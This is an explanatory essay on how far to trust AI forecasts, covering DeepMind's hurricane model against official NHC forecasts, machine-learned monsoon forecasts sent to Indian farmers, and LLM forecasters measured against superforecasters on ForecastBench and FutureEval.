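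The learned models still depend on the older physics-based ones. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) points out that DeepMind's model takes its estimate of the current atmosphere from the European physics-based system. An error in that estimate may therefore make both kinds of model's forecasts wrong.

### From testing to guidance

Every six hours during a storm, an NHC forecaster predicts the position of its centre and the strength of its winds from 12 hours to five days ahead. Afterwards, staff measure each forecast's error and compare it with the error of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official three-day forecasts of position had 71% less error than this baseline, according to the NHC's annual review of its own accuracy, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi,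 Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, then the NHC's science operations officer, describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of "learning and building trust" as the centre took up the new models. The staff and their partners tested the models before using them for real decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to use the models as guidance alongside the physics-based ones. DeepMind's model was not available for the first few storms, and forecasts from some of the other machine-learned models did not always arrive in time.

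The tests mattered because the learned models differed so much. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than the NHC's official forecasts, but it had essentially no skill at predicting storms' strength, because it was trained on reconstructions of past weather that make hurricanes look weaker than they were. Google's developers avoided this problem by adding the recorded strength of past storms to the training data. Lee and See's advice that trust should be specific applies here, since forecasters who trusted AI for everything would have badly underestimated some hurricanes, and rejecting it altogether would have meant ignoring the best track forecasts available.

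### Hurricane Melissa

On 21 October 2025, the National Hurricane Center began issuing forecasts for Melissa, a weak tropical storm in the Caribbean. The models' predicted paths varied widely. Some showed Melissa reaching Haiti as a weak system, and the main American model showed it turning away before it reached Jamaica. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model gave an 80% chance that Melissa would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest rating. Three days ahead, the figure was close to 100%, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026).

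The forecasters moved in the same direction, but more cautiously. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, they predicted a Category 4 hurricane with 125-knot winds over western Jamaica. A day later, their forecast of its position at landfall was off by just 11 nautical miles. Almost three days before landfall, they forecast a Category 5 strike, the first time they had predicted that strength for a storm still in Category 1. Melissa came ashore on 28 October with 160-knot winds and killed 45 people in Jamaica, by a preliminary count.

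Melissa came late in the season, when the forecasters already had months of scores showing that the model worked. Without that record, they might easily have dismissed such a surprising prediction about a weak storm. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) says that machine-learned models, together with better regional hurricane models, gave forecasters the confidence to predict more extreme strengthening.

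Nobody can know what the NHC would have predicted without DeepMind's model. The NHC's own forecasts of Melissa's strength had smaller errors than any model's up to four days ahead, so its forecasters were not simply copying. A single storm is also weak evidence of whether the 80% was well calibrated. KION, a Californian television station, reports that Hogsett and a Google DeepMind representative both warned against judging the model by Melissa alone.

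### The model against the official forecast

Hogsett asked the public to focus on the official forecast, which he called "the most skillful and consistent" and better than any individual model. James Franklin, the former head of the NHC's team of hurricane specialists, reached a different conclusion about 2025. In Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), he said of DeepMind's model, "It was the best guidance we saw this year."

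The NHC's verification report supports Franklin on storm tracks. It gives these average errors for 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), for storms that both predicted:

| Days ahead | Atlantic, NHC | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, NHC | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
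| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The report says that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the NHC in the Atlantic up to three days ahead, but at three days the model's error was 18% smaller than the NHC's. In the eastern Pacific at four days, it was 27% smaller. The NHC did better only at five days in the Atlantic and, by a trivial margin, at the shortest range in the eastern Pacific. The NHC's forecasts of wind strength were about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate at every range in the eastern Pacific.

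Hogsett's claim is easier to defend over a longer period. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts beat every individual model in the NHC's comparison, but DeepMind's model was too new to be included. There are also few independent cases at longer lead times, because the five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm.

The comparison includes only models available to forecasters in time, so the NHC's forecasters had DeepMind's predictions when they made their own. Copying the model would have reduced their average track error, but their choice not to doesn't show that they gave it too little weight, as the radiologists did with their AI. At the start of 2025, nobody knew which of the dozen or so models in the report would be most accurate. It would have been reckless to abandon the usual practice of blending several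 good models for one with no record in live use.

The 2026 season was a fairer test because DeepMind's model began it as the favourite. By 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts had errors up to 30% smaller than the NHC's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Franklin's figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its strength forecasts were about as accurate as the NHC's. The best strength forecasts came from a statistical blend of models that corrects for each model's past errors.

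Then in October the physics-based models predicted that Hurricane Isaias would go further west than it did, towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the outset that it would head for the Florida Panhandle. Three days ahead, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics-based systems predicted landfall a day or more too late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The NHC's forecasts of the storm's strength were again better. Lowry also reports preliminary figures from Franklin, up to mid-October, in which DeepMind's model was still more accurate than the official track forecasts in both oceans.

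Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had twenty named storms and ten hurricanes, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). The NHC published its full review of 2025 in March 2026, so its review of 2026 will probably come in spring 2027.

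Franklin isn't a completely independent judge, because he co-authored the paper on DeepMind's model that appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. So did Hogsett and John Cangialosi, who led the NHC's verification report. Their involvement matters less than it would in a dispute about opinions, because a track error is the distance between two points on a map. Franklin's ranking for 2025 also matches the NHC's tables.

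### Hurricane Lowell and the case for steadiness

The forecasters' main reply is that a forecast's stability matters as well as its average error. People plan evacuations around hurricane forecasts, and an evacuation is expensive to order and dangerous to reverse. A model may move a storm's predicted track one way and then back within twelve hours. NHC forecasters prefer to adjust their forecast gradually until they are sure a change is real. Lowry, who is also Local 10's hurricane specialist, says they knowingly give up some accuracy to do this.

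Hurricane Lowell, in September 2026, provided evidence in favor of both machine-learned and official forecasts. In the three days before it brushed past Hawaii, its track shifted well to the east, which put Kauai and Niihau at risk. Over the life of the storm, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than any competitor, including the NHC. But its predictions for the approach to Hawaii jumped about before settling, while the NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast was right about the track sooner and more consistent about the timing.

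A simplified example shows how a more accurate forecast can be harder to use. Suppose an island's emergency manager will order an evacuation if a storm is forecast to pass within 100 miles. The storm passes 95 miles away. The table gives four successive forecasts of its closest distance to the island, in miles.

| Forecast | Model | Forecaster | Average of the model's last two |
|---|---|---|---|
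| First | 105 | 130 | – |
| Second | 90 | 120 | 97.5 |
| Third | 105 | 110 | 97.5 |
| Fourth | 90 | 98 | 97.5 |

The model's average error is 7.5 miles and the forecaster's is 19.5. But a manager who follows the model will order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later, and order it again six hours after that. If she follows the forecaster, she will order it once, twelve hours later than she could have, and never reverse it. She does best with the last column, the average of the model's two most recent forecasts, which lets her order the evacuation at the second forecast and keep it in place.

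Steady forecasts therefore don't always require a human. If a model's jumps are random, averaging its successive forecasts makes them steadier and more accurate. But if the storm has changed course, averaging delays the warning. The forecasters' claim to add something depends on whether they can tell a real shift from a random one, as they apparently did with Lowell.

It isn't clear how often the NHC's forecasts are steadier than those of DeepMind's model. The NHC's report shows that its forecasts were steadier than those of several leading models from 2023 to 2025, but the comparison leaves out DeepMind's. Hogsett, who left the NHC and founded a weather company in June 2026, praised the learned models for being consistent as well as accurate during Isaias. A steady forecast can also make a forecaster look more reliable than he is, because people may take it as a sign that he knows where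 the storm is going.

Another reason for keeping people in charge, according to the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, is that somebody has to turn a storm's predicted track and strength into warnings about the dangers people will face. The public also gets those warnings from an office it already knows. When Melissa approached, the NHC passed its forecasts to Jamaica's weather service, which warned the public. A family in Kingston could rely on DeepMind's model without having heard of it, by trusting forecasters who had examined its record.

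### Farmers who changed their plans

Farmers in Telangana also usually have to trust an institution. In the trial of an early monsoon forecast there, Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues randomly chose which farmers in about 250 villages received it. The forecast came from a climate model, not one of the new AI weather models, so the trial is evidence about how farmers treat a good forecast, whatever produces it.

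The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that the farmers' responses depended on what they had expected. Farmers who had expected a shorter rainy season than the forecast implied cultivated more land, added new crops and spent 34% more before the harvest. Those who had expected a longer season adjusted in the opposite direction. The forecast also raised food consumption by 7%.

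These opposite reactions are good evidence that farmers used the information in the forecast. If a message from researchers had merely encouraged them, or if they had wanted to seem cooperative, we would expect both groups to have invested more. An average over all the farmers would have hidden much of the effect, because one group's expansion would have partly cancelled out the other's cuts. The farmers acted on a forecast that contradicted their own view, which people in laboratory experiments are often reluctant to do. One reason for the difference may be that a farmer has a whole year's income at stake and knows that her own guess about the monsoon is uncertain.

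A forecast can still have no influence if it doesn't stand out. The Innovation Commission counts six randomised trials of weather forecasts for farmers, five of which found that farmers changed what they did. The exception was in Maharashtra, in western India, where farmers received up to a hundred messages a month, with prices and crop advice as well as the weather.

### A text message to 38 million farmers

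In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture sent machine-learned forecasts of the start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks before the rains. Researchers led by a University of Chicago team first tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoon seasons. The best were Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, and the European centre's AI model. According to the University of Chicago, the team blended the two with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. They also defined the monsoon's start to suit farmers, looking for continuous rain and allowing for the risk of a dry spell after the first showers.

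A blend of probabilities is hard to explain in a text message. Precision Development, the non-profit that designed the messages, held group discussions with farmers and tested different versions to see which they understood. The ministry then sent weekly updates (Precision Development, 2025). The state of Odisha also sent recorded voice messages to about a million farmers. The programme cost about 2.7 US cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total.

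In 2025 the monsoon reached Kerala, at India's southern tip, by 24 May, much earlier than normal, and journalists reported an early monsoon. The rains then moved north for about a week and stopped advancing for nearly three. Many farmers assume that the rains move north from Kerala at the same pace every year, and anyone who relied on that assumption would have expected rain far too soon. The ministry's forecast had predicted the pause, and the Innovation Commission says that farmers received no other forecast of it.

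Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told the organisers that before 2025 he had mostly relied on his own experience and local knowledge. After getting the forecast, he prepared his land earlier and switched to more profitable crops, because he was confident the season would be long enough. The forecast was right, and he said, "I have increased trust in the forecast". He also shared it with his neighbours, who could rely on it because they trusted him.

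Tiwari had some reason to be impressed, because a correct forecast of something unusual is better evidence of skill than a correct forecast of a normal year. Someone guessing would seldom make it. But he had only one forecast season to judge by, while the NHC issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic alone in 2025. The organisers of a programme also prefer to quote a farmer who benefited from it. A single bad forecast could undo his trust even if the model is as good as the tests suggest. The ministry could reduce that risk by telling farmers how often the method would have been right over the past 60 seasons.

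It is also hard to say how much the ministry's name contributed. Farmers usually rely on past knowledge, word of mouth and government bulletins to judge when the rains will come, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the Chicago group that led the testing. A text from the ministry therefore resembled the bulletins they already used. To measure this effect, researchers would have had to send some farmers the same forecast under a different name.

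### What the surveys can show

It is still unclear how many of the 38 million farmers changed their plans. Precision Development arranged telephone surveys of farmers in three states, selecting 15,000 in Odisha, 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar. Such surveys can show whether farmers received and understood a message, which helps in writing later ones.

A survey of farmers who got the forecast can't show what they would have done without it. Suppose 40% of them say they changed their planting date. If 30% would have changed it anyway, perhaps because of the news from Kerala, the forecast affected only 10%. Some farmers may also claim to have used a government forecast because they want to please the interviewer, especially as government call centres carried out some of the surveys.

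The choice of whom to call can also distort the figures. In the first round in Odisha, 70% of the sample came from farmers who had been more likely than average to answer and listen to forecast calls the year before. Suppose 60% of this group used the forecast and 20% of the others did. Usage would then be 48% in the sample, but 40% among all the farmers if the two groups were equally common, so the researchers would need to adjust for the difference.

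Precision Development also ran a randomised comparison in Odisha with 2,058 farmers. Farmers in 57 areas got voice calls and text messages, while those in 61 other areas got only text messages. The comparison can measure what the calls added, but not the effect of the forecast, because both groups received it. If the two groups behaved alike, a text might have been enough, or neither kind of message might have made any difference. The measured difference would also shrink if farmers repeated what they heard on a call to neighbours in text-only areas.

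The Telangana trial remains better evidence that a forecast changes what farmers do, although it was far smaller and tested a different model. The Nobel prize-winning economist Michael Kremer estimates that the national programme probably brought farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. That is plausible because the messages cost so little, but Kremer co-founded Precision Development and sits on its board, and his estimate depends on an assumption about how many farmers acted on the forecast.

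There is some evidence that farmers' trust comes to match a forecast's accuracy over many seasons. The Innovation Commission cites research by Rosenzweig and Udry on India's older forecasts of total monsoon rainfall, which are more accurate in some parts of the country than in others. Where they are more accurate, farmers invest more at planting time after a favourable forecast. Forecast accuracy was not randomly assigned, so farmers in those areas may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if farmers learn from experience which forecasts to rely on when investing.

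## Should decision-makers trust AI forecasts of politics and the economy?

Hurricane forecasters could score DeepMind's model on hundreds of forecasts in a single season. A foreign minister who wants to know whether a ceasefire will hold has only a few loosely similar ceasefires to go by, too few to train a model on. Companies have instead built forecasters for such questions from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. By late 2026 the best of these systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that have a clear answer within a few months. There is much less evidence of how accurate they are on the questions ministers most need to ask, such as what would happen if a policy changed.

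### How the forecasters work

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through a research routine. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe the routine that the company Cassi uses:

1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. The program finds web pages and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date.
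3. Several models each forecast a probability.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final probability.
5. If people are already betting on the question in a prediction market, the program compares its forecast with the market price. When the two differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

Elon Musk's company xAI did much less. It gave its Grok model the question, web search and a programming tool, had it make eight forecasts, and averaged them. The two systems had the same score in early 2026.

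The instructions can be simple too. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives its test bots a summary of the news and asks them to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a no or a yes. It also tells them that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that a good research routine is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

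In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a forecast about respiratory infections, made after some philanthropists had started a project to end the common cold. He asked an AI from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that these infections would halve in the United States by 2040. The AI answered 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. An AI from another company, Preseen, said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same sources and made the same mistakes, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

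### Level with the best humans

Testing a language model on past events is harder than testing a credit score, because the model may have read about the outcome. Telling it to ignore what it has read doesn't work well, and its searches may find pages written after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported accuracy indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, but largely on questions whose answers were already known. It also reported that 1.65% of the search results revealed later information. Live tests are more convincing because nobody knows the answers yet.

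The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs a live test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A computer generates the other half from data such as share prices and deaths in armed conflicts. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the index it uses:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

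A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50%, like Bala with his rain forecasts, scores 50. Asha, whose Brier score was 0.16, would score 60. Harford reported in October 2026 that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster who assigned a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would also score 68.9.

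The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system trailed the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, it would fall at least that far behind by chance about 41% of the time. For the other two companies' systems the figure was around 15%, so the evidence still leaned slightly towards the humans. In October 2025, superforecasters were still modestly ahead of every model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

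Metaculus runs a second live test, FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions during the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and compares them, with 0 meaning that the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they had given 41% to the outcome that happened and the professionals had given it 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score for each season with a human comparison:

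| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead by 0.26 in summer 2026, but if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring result, from 99 questions, was compatible with anything from a professional lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. But a professional lead of 20 points, as in spring 2025, is no longer plausible.

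Decision-makers still have to choose which AI forecasts to trust, because they learn very little about a forecast's quality from knowing only that an AI produced it. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Four of the ten professional forecasters also beat every individual bot.

### Old forecasts from people working alone

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research by Tetlock's team found that forecasters do better in teams than alone. Hatch, the company's head, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that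 the newer systems and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions.

ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty, but the institute that runs it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The complaint that the human forecasters worked alone is only partly fair, because the human score comes from the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, which cancels out individual errors even without discussion.

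Hatch wants a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for humans and bots. FutureEval already meets most of these conditions. Hatch replies that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters, who go through a longer selection and work in teams. Those differences may raise their scores by a few points. But in July, *Not So Fast* cited the professionals' record as evidence for the humans, saying they had led the bots "by a large margin". The spring 2026 results, which Metaculus published in September, no longer showed a large margin.

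The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. New forecasts would solve the problem of the earlier ones being old, but they would not satisfy Good Judgment if the superforecasters again answered only once and worked alone.

### Copying the market

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price before they answer. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and Good Judgment asks whether the leading systems are doing much more than copying.

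*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates that a forecaster who simply submitted the price shown would have scored 70.93 on market questions in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's best system 76.6, but three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than 70.93. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

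Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day their forecasts were due and found 442 significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons, since a few of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. So the objection is right about most AI forecasters, but it does little to distinguish the best ones from the best humans, who also had access to the market price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

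When a busy prediction market already covers a question, a decision-maker can read the price for free and will seldom gain much from an AI forecaster. AI forecasters are more useful for the many questions that no market covers. Their scores on market questions are weak evidence of how well they will do on these other questions, so a contest like FutureEval is a better guide.

### Interest rates and inflation

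The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the probability implied by the market stayed in the low 90s.

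The Fed did cut rates, but that example is weaker evidence than it seems. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for the superforecasters. A forecaster who always rounded 92% up to 100% would score slightly better most of the time and much worse about one time in twelve. The claim depends on the superforecasters' whole record, and the company that reports that record sells their forecasts.

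AI forecasts of inflation and growth have a different weakness, which is that their accuracy can be hard to judge from past data. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a language model was prompted to answer as 2,368 different people and made 118,400 forecasts of the euro area's economy. These were about as accurate as the forecasts in a European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters. But the comparison went back to 2016, and the model's training data may have included some of the earlier results.

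However, the model's forecasts were much closer together than the professionals'. Central bankers can treat disagreement among forecasters as a sign that the future is uncertain. Agreement among thousands of simulated forecasters is weaker evidence of certainty, because their forecasts are more like repeated answers from one person than independent opinions. Forecasts bought from several companies may agree for a similar reason, since many of the companies use the same few underlying models.

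### What would happen if we did it?

Most forecasting tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but a finance minister is more likely to ask whether a stimulus package would prevent a recession. One way to put this to a forecaster is to ask two conditional questions: how likely is a recession if the package passes, and how likely is one if it doesn't?

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. Specialists told Alexander that newer models have probably improved but are still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measure.

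Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead a minister. Suppose the economy is either weak or strong when parliament votes, and parliament is more likely to pass the package when the economy is weak. The table shows what happens in 100 equally likely futures.

| Economy at the time of the vote | Recessions if the package passes | Recessions if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 of 30 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
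| Strong | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All futures | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

The package lowers the risk of recession by 10 percentage points whether the economy is weak or strong. But a perfect forecaster would say that a recession is more likely if the package passes (32.5%) than if it fails (25%), because the package is more likely to pass when the economy is weak. A minister who mistook this difference for the effect of the package would vote against a policy that makes recession less likely.

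Splitting the forecast by the state of the economy gives the right answer, and Alexander explains that an AI could split it by many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which an AI could work through but no human team would. At least one company already does something similar. The method works only if the chosen factors include the ones that matter, and nobody has studied how accurate the results are.

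AI forecasts of politics and the economy are difficult to score because only one of the possible futures happens. The institute's researchers are trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again. This can show whether an AI distinguishes causes from coincidences, although the economy is far more complicated than the game.

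Randomised trials offer another partial solution. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans for economic trials and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. It concludes that the forecasts are useful for forming expectations before a trial's results are known. It adds that policymakers often have no trial to consult, and in those cases an AI only has to be better than a human guess. But this method can only score forecasts about policies that can be randomised, which excludes sanctions, treaties and most interest-rate decisions.

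### Underestimating AI

Forecasters have had particular trouble predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one by then. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single miss like this.

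The superforecasters also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey from early 2026 in which the typical superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. The typical expert said 2030, and the typical member of the public said 2033. Several systems had roughly matched the baseline by July 2026, although many of the superforecasters had warned that beating it would not mean much.

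Asking AI specialists instead may not help. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a writer on AI found that a January forecast about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

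Part of the explanation may be the advice to lean towards the status quo, which works well for governments and borders but badly for a technology that changes every few months. The problem could also affect forecasts that don't mention AI. A ten-year forecast of employment or tax revenue now depends partly on how fast AI improves, so a finance ministry has more reason to doubt it than a forecast for the next quarter.

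### Why governments ignored good forecasts

Human superforecasters have been available for more than a decade, but governments have made little use of them. One reason is that their advantage was smaller than the publicity suggested. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), from the American think tank IFP, traced the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% to a study that combined the superforecasters' predictions with a better method than it used for the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the advantage was about 10%, which could have been due to chance.

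Intelligence agencies have also had successes. American officials warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from December 2021, while forecasters on Metaculus did not consider one more likely than not until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, the Metaculus forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

Cost and delay also discouraged officials from using forecasts, and AI has largely removed both. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question like the one about colds. A ministry could get 500 AI forecasts at $8 each, for a total of $4,000. If many of them were about events in the next few months, it could find out within a year how well the system does on the ministry's own subjects.

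Accurate probabilities can still be hard to act on. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision-makers don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why it is likely, what would make it less likely, and how the alternatives compare. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has a stake in AI forecasting, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He expects AI to help because it can answer a long series of follow-up questions that would take people weeks. But most of those questions are conditional or causal, and AI has its weakest record, or none at all, on such questions.

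Officials often want an explanation more than a number. IFP quotes Michael Story, a superforecaster, as saying that during the Covid pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found it most useful to get "qualitative information explaining the general model of what's going on", such as how the virus spread and what might stop it. AI forecasters also give reasons. In its answer about colds, FutureSearch gave as reasons that more than 200 viruses cause them and that few people would use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. But tournaments score only the probability, so a good record doesn't show that the explanation is sound, and a minister who used it to decide how to slow an epidemic would be relying on untested reasoning.

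Accuracy on average is also little comfort to someone with one big decision to make. If a president orders a rescue mission with a 70% chance of success and it fails, the forecaster's good calibration will console nobody, whether the forecast came from a person or an AI. A government, like an insurer, makes enough decisions to benefit from forecasts that are more accurate on average, but a president who takes the blame for one failure may not find that persuasive. Institutions therefore have more reason to adopt forecasting than their leaders do.

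Scoring forecasts can threaten people's status too. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, praise tournaments for replacing vague language with numbers, but vague language protects advisers who turn out to be wrong. A senior official with thirty years' experience of Russia has little to gain from being compared publicly with an amateur, such as a retired civil servant in Nebraska. Losing to a computer program may be less humiliating, but the official's errors would be just as visible.

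Alexander hopes that people will also find AI forecasts easier to accept, because an 11% chance sounds suspiciously precise from a person but natural from a machine, and because a well-known product needs less explanation than the word "superforecaster". Stradi and Verdickt's study provides some evidence against this, since the American investors in it found a market forecast slightly less credible when it came from AI.

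Alexander believes in AI forecasts but has still rejected one. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his own movement has invested heavily. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He has a point, because the treaty would be unprecedented and forecasters have a poor record on AI. But their errors have mostly been about what AI can do, and this question is largely about whether two rival governments will agree, which is closer to what they do well. An unlikely treaty could also still be a good cause if success would be valuable enough.

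### Forecasting with an assistant

Few experiments have tested how people use AI when they forecast real events. In the best known, Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people questions about the near future and an AI assistant to consult. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that people with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose assistant used a weaker model and gave no numerical forecasts. According to *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), the assistants did not make people's forecasts more alike, so averaging them would still be worthwhile. It adds that other studies have reached more cautious conclusions about such assistants.

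The experiment had two versions of the better assistant, one designed to follow superforecasters' methods and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. Both helped by similar amounts. People may have benefited mainly from having a number to start from, so the result does not show that they could tell good forecasting advice from bad. GPT-4 Turbo was much less accurate than the systems of 2026. With an AI forecaster as good as the best humans, most people would probably do better to copy its answer than to adjust it.

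An organisation can keep people involved without asking them to adjust the AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a rule in which a person and an AI each answer yes or no independently, and a second person decides only if they disagree. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI will both be right on 56% of questions and disagree on 38%. The second person will get 70% of those disagreements right, which adds about 27 percentage points and brings the total to nearly 83%, slightly better than the AI alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people and AI rely on the same news and tend to make some of the same mistakes.

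Harford has a different objection to simply getting a forecast from an AI. He compares it to having an AI write an essay. Even if the essay is good, the person who asked for it has missed the thinking involved in drafting it. Planning exercises are useful partly because they make experts and decision-makers work through the possibilities together. A minister who has spent an afternoon arguing about how a ceasefire might collapse will probably notice the early signs sooner than one who has only read that the chance of collapse is 30%.

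There is some evidence that forecasting moderates people's political views. In a two-year tournament on American politics, active participants held less polarised views than people who didn't forecast and thought their opponents were more moderate, according to Good Judgment's summary of a study by Mellers and colleagues. People who keep forecasting for two years may be unusually open-minded to begin with, so the tournament may not explain the whole difference.

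Officials can keep this benefit while using AI by writing down their own probabilities and reasons before they see the AI's, then discussing the largest differences. This takes longer than reading a number, but it leaves the ministry with a record of both sets of forecasts, which it can score when the outcomes are known.
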